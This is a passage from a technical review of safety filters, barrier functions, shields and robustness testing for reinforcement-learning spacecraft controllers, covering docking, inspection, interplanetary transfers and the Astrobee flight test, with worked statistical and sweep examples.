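The reward penalty therefore didn't guarantee that the policy met the constraint, while the first filter prevented every violation with a delay of less than a second. The more cautious filter was just as safe but much slower, and more than twice as many turns failed to settle as with the policy alone. Yang and Ben-Larbi traced the unsettled cases under the first filter to the policy, which sometimes stopped or circled near the wrong orientation.

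The study used the same moments of inertia in training and testing and included no disturbances, so it doesn't show what happens when the model changes. A rough estimate suggests that a somewhat heavier spacecraft might still stop in time. The maximum torque of 2 N·m can accelerate the spacecraft by about 0.029 rad/s² about the axis with the largest moment of inertia, 70 kg·m². At the edge of a 15-degree cone, this corresponds to about 0.007 in the filter's units, nearly three times the assumed 0.0025.

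### Barrier functions tuned over hidden parameters

Choosing b by hand is easy on a straight line but hard for a spacecraft that has to follow a rotating docking port. Wijayatunga and colleagues use input-constrained barrier functions, which build the thrust limit in layer by layer. The first layer, h₀, is the original safety function. Each later layer is

hᵢ₊₁ = the lowest value of (dhᵢ/dt + θᵢhᵢ) over all permitted thrusts,

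and the filter keeps the spacecraft where all the layers are positive. For the braking spacecraft with h₀ = d, the next layer is h₁ = θ₀d − v, which limits the speed to θ₀ times the distance. The thrust limit enters with the layer after that. The gains θ determine how cautious the filter is, and designers usually fix them.

Wijayatunga and colleagues use a neural network to set new gains at every step, and they trained both feedforward and recurrent versions. For each training episode, they drew hidden parameters, including mass and maximum thrust, from within 10% of their nominal values. The simulator also added errors to the measured state and the delivered thrust. They tested the method on 5,000 docking runs and 500 runs in which a small spacecraft inspected a larger one. A run counted as a failure if it broke a limit or if the quadratic program had no solution.

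| Task | Gains | Mean delta-v | Safe runs | Mean share of points inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | Fixed | 8.2 m/s | 96.9% | – |
| Docking | Feedforward network | 5.7 m/s | 97.1% | – |
| Docking | Recurrent network | 6.2 m/s | 97.3% | – |
| Inspection | Fixed | 289 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| Inspection | Feedforward network | 27 m/s | 88.4% | 32% |
| Inspection | Recurrent network | 3.9 m/s | 100% | 85% |

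Tuning clearly saved fuel, but there is little evidence that it made docking safer. The best and worst docking controllers differ by 20 failures in 5,000 runs, which could be chance. The paper's text gives docking failure rates of 1.7% to 1.9%, which are lower than its table implies. In the inspection task, the filter was less safe with the feedforward network than with fixed gains.

Roughly 3% of docking runs failed although a barrier filter controlled every one of them, so the theoretical guarantee did not hold under the simulated errors. The standard proof also assumes fixed gains, and the gains determine which states count as safe. If the network changes the gains in flight, that change alone can put a state outside the certified set that was inside it one step earlier.

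### Shielded inspection across low Earth orbits

Stephenson and Schaub, in *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics*, a 2025 conference paper, avoid the problem of a QP without a solution. Their policy controls an inspecting spacecraft that fires short burns and coasts between them. For each burn, it chooses the direction, the size and how long to coast afterwards. Before the burn, a filter of the kind that researchers call a shield looks for the smallest change that meets two conditions:

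- for the next four orbits, the coasting path stays outside a keep-out zone around every other spacecraft;
- after that, the path either repeats itself or drifts away for good, so there is no collision even if the engine never fires again.

The shield can always fall back on cancelling the burn, because the spacecraft is already coasting on a path that met both conditions at the previous check. The barrier filter in the braking example lacks this fallback, because coasting towards a station is unsafe.

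Each test used a different orbit for the inspected object, at altitudes between 500 and 1,100 km. The shield computes relative motion from that orbit, so it adapts to each test without retraining. For each setup, the table compares 1,000 runs without the shield to 1,000 with it.

| Setup | Collisions | Successful runs | Delta-v | Duration in orbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 1.0% → 0% | 98.7% → 99.7% | 2.6 → 2.9 m/s | 2.2 → 2.4 |
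| Two inspectors, policy trained alone | 15.0% → 0% | 84.9% → 99.9% | 4.7 → 5.2 m/s | 1.7 → 1.8 |
| Two inspectors, policy trained in pairs | 3.6% → 0% | 96.3% → 93.3% | 3.6 → 4.2 m/s | 2.4 → 3.0 |

With one inspector, the shield changed more than a third of the burns, by 0.05 m/s on average. The second setup was hardest for the shield because neither inspector's policy received information about the other spacecraft, and both tended to fly to the same well-lit spot.

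These runs also test the shield with an inaccurate model. The simulator included the Earth's equatorial bulge and atmospheric drag, which the shield's equations left out, and no collisions occurred in 3,000 shielded runs. The test is mild, however, because the bulge's pull is almost the same on two spacecraft a few hundred metres apart and the drag is similar, so most of the missing force cancels in their relative motion. This cancellation would not help a filter that protects a minimum altitude, because drag directly lowers the altitude.

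### Transferring the certificate itself

A certificate is the function and proof that establish a filter's safety, such as a valid barrier function. Deriving one for a complicated vehicle is difficult, so some researchers prove safety on a simple model and carry the result over. In Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, the barrier function for the real system is

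h_real(x) = h_simple(Π(x)) − φ(V).

Π(x) is the state of the simple model that best matches the real state x. V measures how far apart the two states are, and the margin φ grows with V. The construction needs several assumptions:

- an interface translates every real action into an action for the simple model;
- under that interface, V shrinks over time, fast enough for φ to make up for the remaining mismatch;
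- the best-matching state is unique and changes smoothly with x;
- any mismatch in the dynamics has a bound that depends on V and is zero when V is zero.

The last assumption is a serious problem when physical parameters change. A spacecraft with a weak engine and its model both have position and velocity as their state. The best match is therefore the identical state, so V and the margin are both zero. But the two still accelerate differently under the same command. The interface can correct for this if the engine is known to deliver 95% thrust, but an unknown loss of thrust violates the assumption.

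The proof also wrongly applies the barrier condition to every action of the simple model, when the definition of a barrier function guarantees only that at least one action satisfies it. A valid proof would require that the real actuators can reproduce such an action. The braking example doesn't meet this requirement, because the simple model can decelerate at 0.02 m/s² and the real spacecraft can't.

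Bousias and colleagues tested the method on one simulated quadrotor, modeled as a point with controllable acceleration, flying between spherical obstacles. The filtered flight avoided every obstacle that the unfiltered one would have hit. In this test, the mismatch in the dynamics and V at the matching state are both zero by construction, so the margin had no effect.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, transfer a probability of safety instead of a barrier function, and they use no filter. In a cascade system, an inner state affects an outer one but not the reverse. On a spacecraft, the direction it points in determines where the thrust goes, while its position has little effect on how it turns. They train the policy on a reduced model in which it sets the inner state directly. In deployment, a separate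 controller tries to follow those commands. The probability of staying safe for the whole flight is then at least

1 − δ − L(q₀ + βD)/(1 − ρ).

δ is the failure probability allowed in the reduced model, q₀ is the initial tracking error and D bounds the total change in the commands over the flight. The tracking error shrinks by the factor ρ at each step and grows by β times any change in the command. L bounds how much the distribution of the next outer state changes, in total variation, per unit of tracking error.

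The proof bounds the difference between the two models at each step by L times the tracking error. It then sums these bounds over the flight. The shrinking errors form a geometric series, which gives the factor 1/(1 − ρ).

The theorem requires both models to have the same outer dynamics, the same distribution of starting states and some noise in the motion. It therefore covers a spacecraft that turns more slowly than expected, but not errors in the model's mass, thrust or μ.

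For orbit transfer, the bound is also very weak. If the spacecraft with an electric engine accelerates at 0.0005 m/s² and gets a new command every minute, each command changes its velocity by 0.03 m/s. If random forces add noise of 1 mm/s per step, L is about 12 per radian of pointing error. With ρ = 0.5, β = 1, no initial error and commands that turn by a total of one radian, the bound is 1 − δ − 24, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. Less noise makes L larger, which is the same weakness of total variation that made the simulation lemma useless for deterministic orbits.

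Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a point exactly on its safety limit. They varied the inner controller's speed and damping, with 100 starting states per setting. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (natural frequency of 5 rad/s or less) and poorly damped (damping ratio of 0.6 or less). This supports the qualitative claim that good tracking preserves safety. However, they did not compute the bound for the quadrotor, and their training constraint was looser than the theorem requires. The theorem limits the expected total number of unsafe steps to δ, whereas the training code limited the discounted average per step to δ. With δ at 0.025, a 200-step flight could contain about five unsafe steps.

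### Why the policy still has to transfer

The shielded inspectors are the best evidence that a filter can replace a transferable policy. Their policy was trained without a second spacecraft and collided with one in 15% of runs without the shield, which prevented every collision. A filter can also enforce limits that differ from those in training. In one of Stephenson and Schaub's example flights, the shield kept the inspector 100 m from the object instead of 10 m, without retraining. A similar filter could correct the rescaled policy that treats an altitude of 106 km at Mars as safe, because engineers can set the filter to the true limit of 200 km.

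This protection depends on the accuracy of the filter's model. In the braking example, a model error of just 5% was enough for it to fail. Updating the model in flight helps, as the adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues does, but the filter then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

The measured state also has to be accurate. With b at 0.019 m/s² and a true speed of 2 m/s, a speed reading 0.05 m/s too low makes the calculated stopping distance 5 m too short, about the same error as the 5% loss of thrust caused. A designer has to add a margin for navigation errors to the one for the engine.

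Methods also differ in what they do when no action passes the check. Stephenson and Schaub's shield keeps the spacecraft coasting, and Dawson and colleagues relax the condition. Stricter constructions avoid states where no action passes by staying well inside the safe set, but this also rules out some states from which the spacecraft could still recover. Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues (*Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) train a second barrier function for those recoverable states and report that 7% to 8% more runs stayed within the limits. A neural network outputs this second function, so its reliability depends on training rather than on the original proof.

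A filter also doesn't help the policy reach its goal. Ong and Ames warn that departing from the original controller can defeat its objective. When the two inspectors were trained as a pair, the shield removed all collisions, but 6.8% of runs then ran out of time, compared with none without the shield. The standard QP also minimizes the correction only one step ahead, which can lead to many small corrections that use more propellant than one early change of course.

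On a long transfer, the filter can keep overriding a policy indefinitely if the policy doesn't suit the target dynamics. The earlier example policy raises an Earth orbit by firing until the spacecraft reaches 9.88 km/s. If it were used on the 7,000 km orbit around Mars, a filter with the correct μ and an upper limit of 45,000 km from the planet's centre would stop the burn at 3.25 km/s, so the spacecraft would not escape. But the policy would command more thrust each time the spacecraft returned to the low point, and the filter would block it every time. The spacecraft would stay within its limits but never start the second burn, which would put it into the target orbit.

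## Spacecraft policies tested under changed dynamics

Most tests of learned spacecraft policies under changed dynamics add small forces, thrust errors or noise, and check whether the spacecraft still reaches its target. Few of these tests include a safety limit, so they provide more evidence about performance than about safety.

### Adding forces to an orbit raise

*OrbitZoo* (Oliveira, Dyreby and colleagues, 2025) trained policies under point-mass gravity and tested them in a more realistic simulator that added irregularities in the Earth's gravity field, the pull of the Sun and Moon, sunlight pressure, and drag.

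In the simplest task, a 250 kg satellite at an altitude of 2,000 km must raise its orbit by 30 km. The best solution is a Hohmann transfer with two burns of 6.16 m/s, 64 minutes apart. The policy receives the orbit's size, shape and orientation, the satellite's position along it, and the remaining fuel. Every five seconds it sets whether the engine fires, how hard and in which direction. The satellite reached the target orbit with and without the added forces, although the policy wasted some thrust on sideways burns that tilted the orbit.

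This test was easy because an episode lasts 83 minutes, less than one revolution, so the new forces have little time to change the orbit. The largest of these forces, from the Earth's equatorial bulge, changes the semi-major axis by a few hundred metres at most. The engine also has more thrust than the transfer needs, and the tank holds enough propellant for about 55 times the transfer's delta-v.

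The test had no safety limit, and the tolerance on the final orbit is too loose to act as one. It allows eccentricity errors that could shift the orbit's lowest point by nearly 60 km, twice the height of the climb.

In a second task, a 650 kg satellite climbs from an altitude of about 10,000 km towards an object at 40,000 km. The satellite still approached the object when the extra forces were present, and it also made progress from a higher, more elongated starting orbit that the policy had not been trained on. When it started from a lower orbit, at 5,000 km, it ran out of propellant before reaching the object.

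Oliveira and colleagues say this failure was expected, because a climb from deeper in the Earth's gravity takes more propellant. That can't be the whole explanation, because a slow spiral from the lower orbit needs roughly 3 km/s of delta-v and the satellite's 150 kg of propellant provides 7.7 km/s. The policy seems to have flown very inefficiently from an unfamiliar start, and its reward did not penalise propellant use.

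Only the collision-avoidance task has an explicit safety threshold: the satellite must keep its probability of hitting a piece of debris below one in a million. In training, it always starts two days before the closest approach. It forecasts the encounter with a point-mass model, but its true motion also includes drag in training and all the extra forces in the test.

With two days' warning, the policy lowered the forecast probability early and kept it down, though the forecast fluctuated more under the realistic forces. With four days' warning, the probability at the originally predicted time of closest approach rose unexpectedly. Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to growing uncertainty in the positions of both objects and suggest training with a random number of days of warning.

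These probabilities all come from the satellite's forecast, which ignores the bulge. Over two days, a point-mass forecast of this orbit falls roughly 2,000 km behind the real satellite. Some of that error cancels because the debris follows a similar orbit in the opposite direction. Still, the true risk may have exceeded the threshold even when the forecast probability was low.

In a fourth task, four satellites had to spread out evenly around the geostationary orbit. In 30 simulations with random starting positions, they improved their spacing under both the simple and the realistic forces. Success depended on the starting arrangement, and the task had no minimum distance between satellites.

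The realistic simulator also has errors. Oliveira and colleagues compared it with published trajectories of 31 Starlink satellites, after adjusting drag, reflectivity and satellite radius to improve the match. Over 16.6 hours, the typical position error averaged 24 m in the best group of satellites and 1.9 km in the worst. They attribute the large errors to missing information about the satellites' physical properties, which might also be unavailable to a policy in real use.

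### Thrust errors on the way to Mars

Srinivas and Martin, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Designing Robust Low-Thrust Interplanetary Trajectories*, left the forces alone and changed how the engine carries out its commands. Their spacecraft has a mass of 1,000 kg and an engine with 0.5 N of thrust. It flies from Earth to Mars in 359 days, and the policy chooses a change in velocity every nine days. Training included no errors. Each test then added one kind:

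- **Actuator noise**: a random error of 25 m/s (one standard deviation) in each component of the velocity change. At launch, the most the engine can deliver in nine days is about 390 m/s.
- **Misalignment**: a 5° rotation of the thrust about a random axis, fixed for the whole flight.
- **Missed thrust**: one engine failure at a random time, which lasts nine days in 90% of cases and never more than 27.

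They compared PPO with a version called RS-PPO that maximises

E[β exp(βR)],

where R is the return of a flight. If β is negative, flights with low returns get extra weight. With β = −0.005, for example, a flight whose return is 100 points lower counts 1.65 times as much. The table shows the average distance from Mars at arrival, over five training runs with 1,000 flights each.

| Test condition | PPO | RS-PPO, β = −0.005 |
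|---|---|---|
| No errors | 4.9 million km | 1.0 million km |
| Actuator noise | 7.2 million km | 1.7 million km |
| Misalignment | 10.0 million km | 2.6 million km |
| Missed thrust | 8.4 million km | 2.1 million km |

RS-PPO arrived closer to Mars than PPO in every condition, but it was already five times closer without any errors. Errors increased its miss distance by a slightly larger factor than PPO's. Misalignment multiplied RS-PPO's miss distance by 2.5 and PPO's by 2.0.

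Much of the advantage may therefore come from better training. Without errors, the standard deviation of PPO's results was larger than their mean, so some training runs may have found poor policies. A risk-*seeking* version, with β = 0.005, also beat PPO in all three error tests. Srinivas and Martin suggest that it explored more widely during training. They found the best β by trial and error, and a more cautious setting of −0.01 was not much better than PPO.

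Neither method was accurate enough for a mission. Even the best average in the table lies well outside Mars's sphere of influence, the region within about 577,000 km of the planet where its gravity dominates. Arrival accuracy was only a term in the reward, so the experiment had no constraint that a policy could violate. When there were no errors, RS-PPO also used more propellant than PPO, arriving with 391 kg of its launch mass compared with 429 kg.

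### Noise that training left out

Chaudhary and colleagues included probabilistic limits in their Earth–Mars transfer and then tested how much unfamiliar noise the policy could tolerate. A conventional optimiser first plans a series of short burns with a total delta-v of 10.06 km/s. At each burn, the policy adds a correction to the plan and sets a matrix of feedback gains, which convert deviations from the path into further corrections.

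Training penalised the policy if it broke any of three limits:

- each burn has to stay below 0.76 km/s on 95% of flights;
- 95% of flights have to arrive inside Mars's sphere of influence;
- the spread of positions and velocities at arrival has to stay within a set bound.

The training flights started with random errors in position and velocity but had no noise during flight. The tests added this noise at a nominal level and then increased it. Each evaluation used 100,000 flights.

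| Noise level | Flights reaching Mars's sphere of influence | Miss distance, 95th percentile | Delta-v, 95th percentile | All limits met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% | 220,000 km | 12.66 km/s | Yes |
| 15 times nominal | 100% | 255,000 km | 12.65 km/s | Yes |
| 29.7 times | 100% | 357,000 km | 12.64 km/s | No |
| 48.9 times | 94.9% | 578,000 km | 12.60 km/s | No |
| 60 times | 61.4% | 742,000 km | 12.57 km/s | No |

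At the nominal noise level, the policy met every limit, and its 95th-percentile delta-v was 5.5% lower than that of an earlier robust optimisation method. As the noise grew, the first limit the policy broke was the one on arrival spread, at about 30 times the nominal level. That factor overstates the policy's robustness, because nominal noise has almost no effect. Even without noise, the 95th-percentile miss distance was 221,000 km.

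Delta-v fell slightly as the noise increased, even when more than a third of the flights missed Mars, so propellant use would not have revealed the failures.

In the test, the policy also received information that a real spacecraft may lack. One of the policy's inputs is the current spread of possible positions and velocities. The simulator calculates this spread from all the simulated flights, so it includes the effect of the extra noise. On a single spacecraft, navigation software would have to estimate the spread. If the noise level set in that software were too low, the policy would receive a misleading input.

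The limit on burns is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to each burn separately. If each of 20 burns exceeded the cap on 5% of flights, independently of the others, 64% of flights would exceed it at least once. The published figures give the margin for the worst burn, so readers can't tell from them how many flights stayed under the cap on every burn.

The group applied the same method to a rocket landing on Earth, a 20-second descent from 3 km. Nominal noise mattered much more here, increasing the horizontal scatter at touchdown from 0.22 to 0.97 m (one standard deviation), just inside the 1 m bound, while propellant use stayed the same. The average path also had to stay within a cone above the landing site, but individual flights could leave the cone without counting as violations.

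### Training for one departure or many

In *Reachability-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Impulse Interplanetary Transfers*, Chaudhary, Armellin and Holt (2026) tested changes in departure position and velocity without changing the physics. They used the same Earth–Mars transfer and the same cap of 0.76 km/s on each burn.

Their policy chooses waypoints instead of burns. At each step, the software calculates the positions the spacecraft could reach by the next step using anything from no thrust to nearly the full cap. To a good approximation, these positions fill an ellipsoid. The policy picks a point inside it, and a standard orbital calculation (a Lambert solver) finds the burn that leads there. The solver also computes the last two burns so that the spacecraft matches Mars's position and velocity exactly. If the policy chooses poor waypoints, the simulated spacecraft still arrives,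 but the final burns may exceed the cap.

Three policies were trained on a single departure state and three on 100 states, spread from two days before the nominal departure to two days after it. The flight time and target state stayed fixed. All six policies were then tested on the same 10,000 departures from that four-day window.

| Training | Flights with every burn under the cap | Average delta-v |
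|---|---|---|
| One departure state | 6.5% | 10.33 km/s |
| 100 departure states | 100% | 10.31 km/s |

Policies trained on one state and on many states used almost the same average delta-v, but those trained on one state broke the limit on more than nine flights in ten. They worked for only about six hours of the 96-hour window. Even at the nominal departure they had little margin, with a final burn that averaged 0.746 km/s, less than 2% below the limit. This fits the earlier argument that optimisation leaves little margin at a limit. Training on many states removed the violations and increased the delta-v of the nominal transfer by only 0.6%.

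However, these results cover only the range used in training. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test a departure three days early or an engine with a lower cap. The perfect arrivals also depend on the solver using exactly the same gravity model as the simulated spacecraft.

### How far these tests are from another planet

No published study appears to have tested an orbit-transfer policy with safety limits around another central body without changing the policy. Existing tests change the dynamics much less. The table compares the acceleration from each change with the central body's gravity at the same place.

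| Change | Size relative to local gravity |
|---|---|
| Pull of the Moon, in the 2,000 km orbit raise | 0.00003% |
| Earth's equatorial bulge, in the same orbit | 0.09% |
| 5° thrust misalignment, leaving Earth for Mars | 0.7% |
| Complete loss of thrust, leaving Earth for Mars | 8% |
| Mars in place of the Earth, at the same orbital radius | 89% |

Small forces can still matter if they act for long enough, as when the pull of the equatorial bulge turns an orbital plane. But changing the planet would greatly alter the orbit raise from *OrbitZoo*. If the satellite made the same first burn at the same distance from the centre of Mars, the far side of its orbit would rise by about 91 km instead of 30 km. The satellite would take more than three hours to coast there, so the 83-minute episode would end long before the second burn was due.

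Physical scaling would remove most of this difference. In the earlier example of scaling a policy from Earth to Mars, the remaining mismatch from the planets' flattening was about 0.1% of local gravity, close to the largest force Oliveira and colleagues added. Their orbit raise is therefore weak evidence that a correctly scaled policy could tolerate such a mismatch for part of a revolution. A low-thrust spiral takes hundreds of revolutions, so the effect of the mismatch has far more time to build up.

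The waypoint policy would be a good candidate for a first test around another body. Its ellipsoids and Lambert solver both take μ from a model that an engineer could replace. The cap on each burn, which is 2.6% of the Earth's orbital speed in the original problem, would also have to change to 2.6% of the reference speed in the new one.

The close-range studies by Fereoli and colleagues and by Wijayatunga and colleagues changed the vehicle's thrust or mass, not the central body.

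The survey by Lu and colleagues, which covers literature up to October 2026, points to the same gap. It cites spacecraft uses of constrained MDPs, including debris avoidance, attitude control and lunar rover planning. For robust MDPs, which plan for the worst case, it lists only potential uses, such as handling uncertain gravity or inertia. It also cautions that testing a policy under random conditions is not the same as solving a robust MDP.

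### Tests on hardware

In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) flew a learned policy on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that uses electric fans to move inside the International Space Station. The policy replaced the robot's usual motion controller. Its inputs are the robot's velocities and its distance and rotation from a goal, and its outputs are three forces and three torques.

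The main physical parameter varied in training was mass, because it was not known whether the robot would carry a payload on the station. The robot normally weighs 9.1 kg. Training followed a curriculum of 22 levels, in which goals moved further away and the mass varied by up to 1.5 kg in either direction. For comparison, one policy was trained without a curriculum or mass changes, and another with mass changes of up to 9.1 kg. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in simulation, to within 10 cm and 20 degrees.

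| Training | Normal mass | Mass varied by up to 2 kg | Mass varied by up to 9.1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum, fixed mass | 9.8% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Curriculum, up to 1.5 kg | 92.0% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Curriculum, up to 9.1 kg | 95.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

Mass made little difference to any of the policies. The policy trained with fixed mass failed about nine times in ten even in its training conditions, so it failed because of poor training, not poor transfer. The curriculum policies kept working far outside the smaller mass range. This is plausible because the robot corrects its position continuously and has a generous tolerance, but most of these policies' failures also occurred at normal mass.

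Stewart and colleagues used a second simulator, from NASA, to compare the policies with the robot's usual controller on a half-metre move away from the dock. They made the robot 2 kg and then 7 kg lighter. By their error measure, the usual controller was at least as robust as the learned policies, although it began to oscillate with the larger change.

The policy trained with the smaller mass range then controlled a real robot floating on air bearings over a granite table. It completed its manoeuvres with and without a robotic arm attached, which is direct evidence that it could tolerate a change in mass on hardware. On the table, the robot could only move in two directions and rotate about one axis.

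On the station, the same policy undocked the robot, rotated it, moved it and docked it again. During the undocking, the robot stopped short of the 0.5 m target but within the accepted tolerance. The flight tested transfer from simulation to real hardware, but it did not compare different masses in orbit.

It did not test a safety constraint either. The reward discouraged high speeds but set no limit on them, and the tolerance was the same for stopping short and overshooting. The direction of the error matters for safety because a robot that stops short of its target is closer to the dock than planned. It could break a minimum-clearance rule while the manoeuvre still counted as successful.

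Astrobee's flight also provides little evidence about a change of central body. The robot and the station orbit the Earth together, so gravity hardly affects a half-metre movement relative to the station. The other orbital demonstration that Lu and colleagues count involved pointing a small satellite. Pointing depends mainly on the satellite's moments of inertia and the torques acting on it, and μ affects it only through weak gravitational torques. The floating laboratory robot from Krantz and colleagues reproduced scaled orbital motion, but not with a learned policy.

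## Robustness analysis before a claim of safe transfer

No published study has tested the transfer of a learned orbit-transfer policy with safety limits to another planet, so an engineer who wants to attempt it must first produce evidence that the transfer is safe. The engineer starts by stating a precise safety claim, then looks for violations of it and, where the tools allow, tries to prove that there are none.

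In a small example of these steps, a frozen policy has learned the first burn of the transfer from 7,000 to 42,164 km around the Earth, and outputs it as 0.310 times the circular speed. An operator wants to use the policy on the 3,727 km orbit around Mars, where the same burn should raise the far side of the orbit to 22,450 km. Software outside the network converts 0.310 to 1.05 km/s and uses its assumed thrust and launch mass to calculate how long to run the engine. The policy doesn't correct the burn while the engine runs.

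### Fixing the claim

The claim in this example has four parts:

- the parameter set: thrust and launch mass each lie within 1% of their assumed values and stay there throughout the burn;
- the constraint: the spacecraft never goes more than 23,400 km from the centre of Mars, which keeps it just inside the orbit of the moon Deimos;
- the tolerated failure probability: at most 0.1% of flights break this limit;
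- the software: one exact version of the network and all the code around it.

The errors are present from the start, so the claim does not cover an engine that weakens halfway through the burn. Wibowo and colleagues treat that case separately.

The constraint is in kilometres, not normalised units. The simulator should check it on the spacecraft's true state instead of the navigation system's estimate.

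Anyone making the claim also has to state whether the 0.1% is an average over all the spacecraft the manufacturer might deliver or a much stricter limit that applies to every combination of thrust and mass in the set.

The network's weights are only part of the controller. If the conversion code still contained the Earth's μ, the same network would command a burn of 3.20 km/s and the spacecraft would escape from Mars. The engineer therefore has to freeze the physical units, training statistics, clipping limits, control interval and number format along with the weights. Changing any of them later produces a different controller, and the tests have to start again.

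### Sweeping parameters singly and jointly

A parameter sweep runs the policy at chosen values of the uncertain parameters. If we ignore the mass lost during the burn, the speed gained is proportional to thrust divided by launch mass. The table shows the resulting margin to the 23,400 km limit for nine combinations.

| Launch mass | Thrust 1% low | Thrust as assumed | Thrust 1% high |
|---|---|---|---|
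| 1% low | 950 km | 170 km | **−650 km** |
| As assumed | 1,670 km | 950 km | 180 km |
| 1% high | 2,350 km | 1,670 km | 950 km |

Varying one parameter at a time covers only the middle row and the middle column, where no violation occurs. But a light spacecraft with a strong engine overshoots the limit by 650 km, and finding this case requires a joint sweep of both parameters.

Propellant use stays within 1% of the plan in all nine flights, so a reward based on propellant would not reveal the problem. Lu and colleagues recommend reporting violations per run alongside the expected cost. The worst margin is also useful, because margins of 170 km and 2,350 km both count as zero violations. When two parameters vary, an engineer can map the results and measure the area without violations, similar to the controllable area used earlier for performance.

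The number of runs in a joint sweep grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. With eight uncertain parameters, varying each one alone at three values takes 17 runs, while testing every combination takes 6,561. A grid can also miss a violation between its points.

### Random sampling and its limits

Random sampling draws all the parameters, the starting state and any noise at once from a chosen distribution. The number of runs needed depends on how small a failure rate the engineer wants to rule out, not on the number of parameters.

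If each flight breaks the limit with probability p, the probability that n independent flights show no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 runs produce no violations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 runs would have no violations.

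This assumes that the engineer chose the number of runs beforehand. One violation in 3,000 runs raises the bound to 0.16%. A test plan that allows one violation needs about 4,740 runs to reach 0.1%. Adding runs after each violation until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high, and so does testing ten policies and keeping whichever passes. To keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%, each of the ten tests can have a risk of only 0.5%, which raises the number of runs needed without a violation from 3,000 to about 5,300.

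A few successful trials don't rule out a high failure rate. Lu and colleagues report that a learned policy on the small satellite InnoCube met its 1° pointing criterion in all seven trials in orbit, while the satellite's usual controller met it in three of seven. Even if the trials were independent, seven successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution used to generate the runs. In the Mars example, if thrust and mass errors are spread evenly over ±1%, about 7.6% of flights break the limit. With the same policy, only about 0.5% break it if the errors follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of a third of a per cent, although nearly all the errors still lie within ±1%.

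Pooling tests has a similar effect. Stephenson and Schaub did 1,000 shielded inspection runs in each of three setups and saw no collisions. The 3,000 runs together bound the collision rate at 0.1% for an equal mix of the setups, but the bound for each setup separately is 0.3%.

Rare combinations of parameters are the hardest to cover. Suppose that a corner of the parameter set has a probability of 1 in 2,000, and that the policy always fails there but never elsewhere. The chance that none of 3,000 random runs falls in that corner is (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. A claim that the average failure rate is below 0.1% would still be true, since the actual rate is 0.05%, but a spacecraft with parameters in that corner would fail on every flight.

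Reducing the chance of missing this corner to 1% would take about 9,200 runs. Sampling suspicious regions separately takes fewer. If the policy fails on at least 5% of flights in a region, 59 runs there have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

### Searching for the worst case

An optimiser can look for violations directly by choosing parameters that make the margin as small as possible:

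minimise margin(ξ) over all contexts ξ in the parameter set.

In the Mars example, the margin shrinks with more thrust and with less mass, so a search that starts from the assumed values raises thrust and lowers mass until it reaches the corner with the 650 km violation. Estimating how the margin changes with each of eight parameters takes nine simulations per step, compared with 6,561 for the three-value grid.

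The search needs a continuous margin because a score of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise is flat almost everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction. If flights include random noise, the engineer can reuse the same random numbers for each set of parameters, or search for the context with the highest estimated failure rate.

A violation found by an optimiser is a counterexample that others can rerun. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because the optimiser can stop at a local minimum and miss a worse case elsewhere. Starting the search from many points reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

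In the Mars example, the search also shows how to make the claim valid. Only the ratio of thrust to mass matters, and it may exceed its assumed value by at most 1.2%. If engineers know the launch mass to within 0.2%, the worst case stays about 20 km inside the limit. They could also aim for a lower orbit, but that would change the policy's target and require new tests.

### Proving safety with reachability analysis

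Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. The software starts with every state the spacecraft might be in, such as all positions and speeds within given ranges. It calculates bounds on the commands the network could give for those states, then a set that contains every state the spacecraft could reach before the next command. It repeats both calculations from the new set at each control step. If none of the resulting sets touches the unsafe region, no flight in the model that begins in the starting set can enter that region during that time.

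Reachability analysis can treat an uncertain parameter as an extra state that never changes. In a 2026 comparison of reachability tools, JuliaReach handled an unknown disturbance to a car's acceleration this way. The resulting proof covers every constant value of the disturbance within the given range, but not a disturbance that varies during the drive.

The calculated sets have to be larger than the true ones, because exact shapes soon become too complicated to store. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of x at every step. The true range halves to ±0.5. If the software treats the correction as independent of x, it combines ranges of ±1 and ±0.5 to get ±1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001, but the calculated one is about ±58. Better methods track the dependence, but they still have to approximate each neuron and each nonlinear term in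 the dynamics.

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error but takes more computation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 control problems. One tool needed 1,024 pieces and 58 minutes to prove that a quadrotor would reach its target height and stay there for the rest of a five-second flight. Each extra parameter that needs splitting multiplies the number of pieces.

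Two of the problems are relevant to spacecraft. In the first, a network controls the orientation of a rotating body and must keep it out of a set of unsafe states for three seconds. Three of the tools proved that it does, in three to seven seconds of computing time, for a starting set only 0.01 units wide in each of its six dimensions. The results for the fourth tool, immrax, are unclear because the report's table and text disagree.

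The second problem is docking. A 12 kg spacecraft starts 70 to 106 m from its target along each of two axes and moves at up to 0.28 m/s along each. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has to keep its speed below 0.2 m/s plus an allowance that grows with distance. No tool proved this from the full starting set for the required 40 seconds. The sets calculated by CORA grew until they were useless, although its simulated flights looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds, which left a quarter of the original set.

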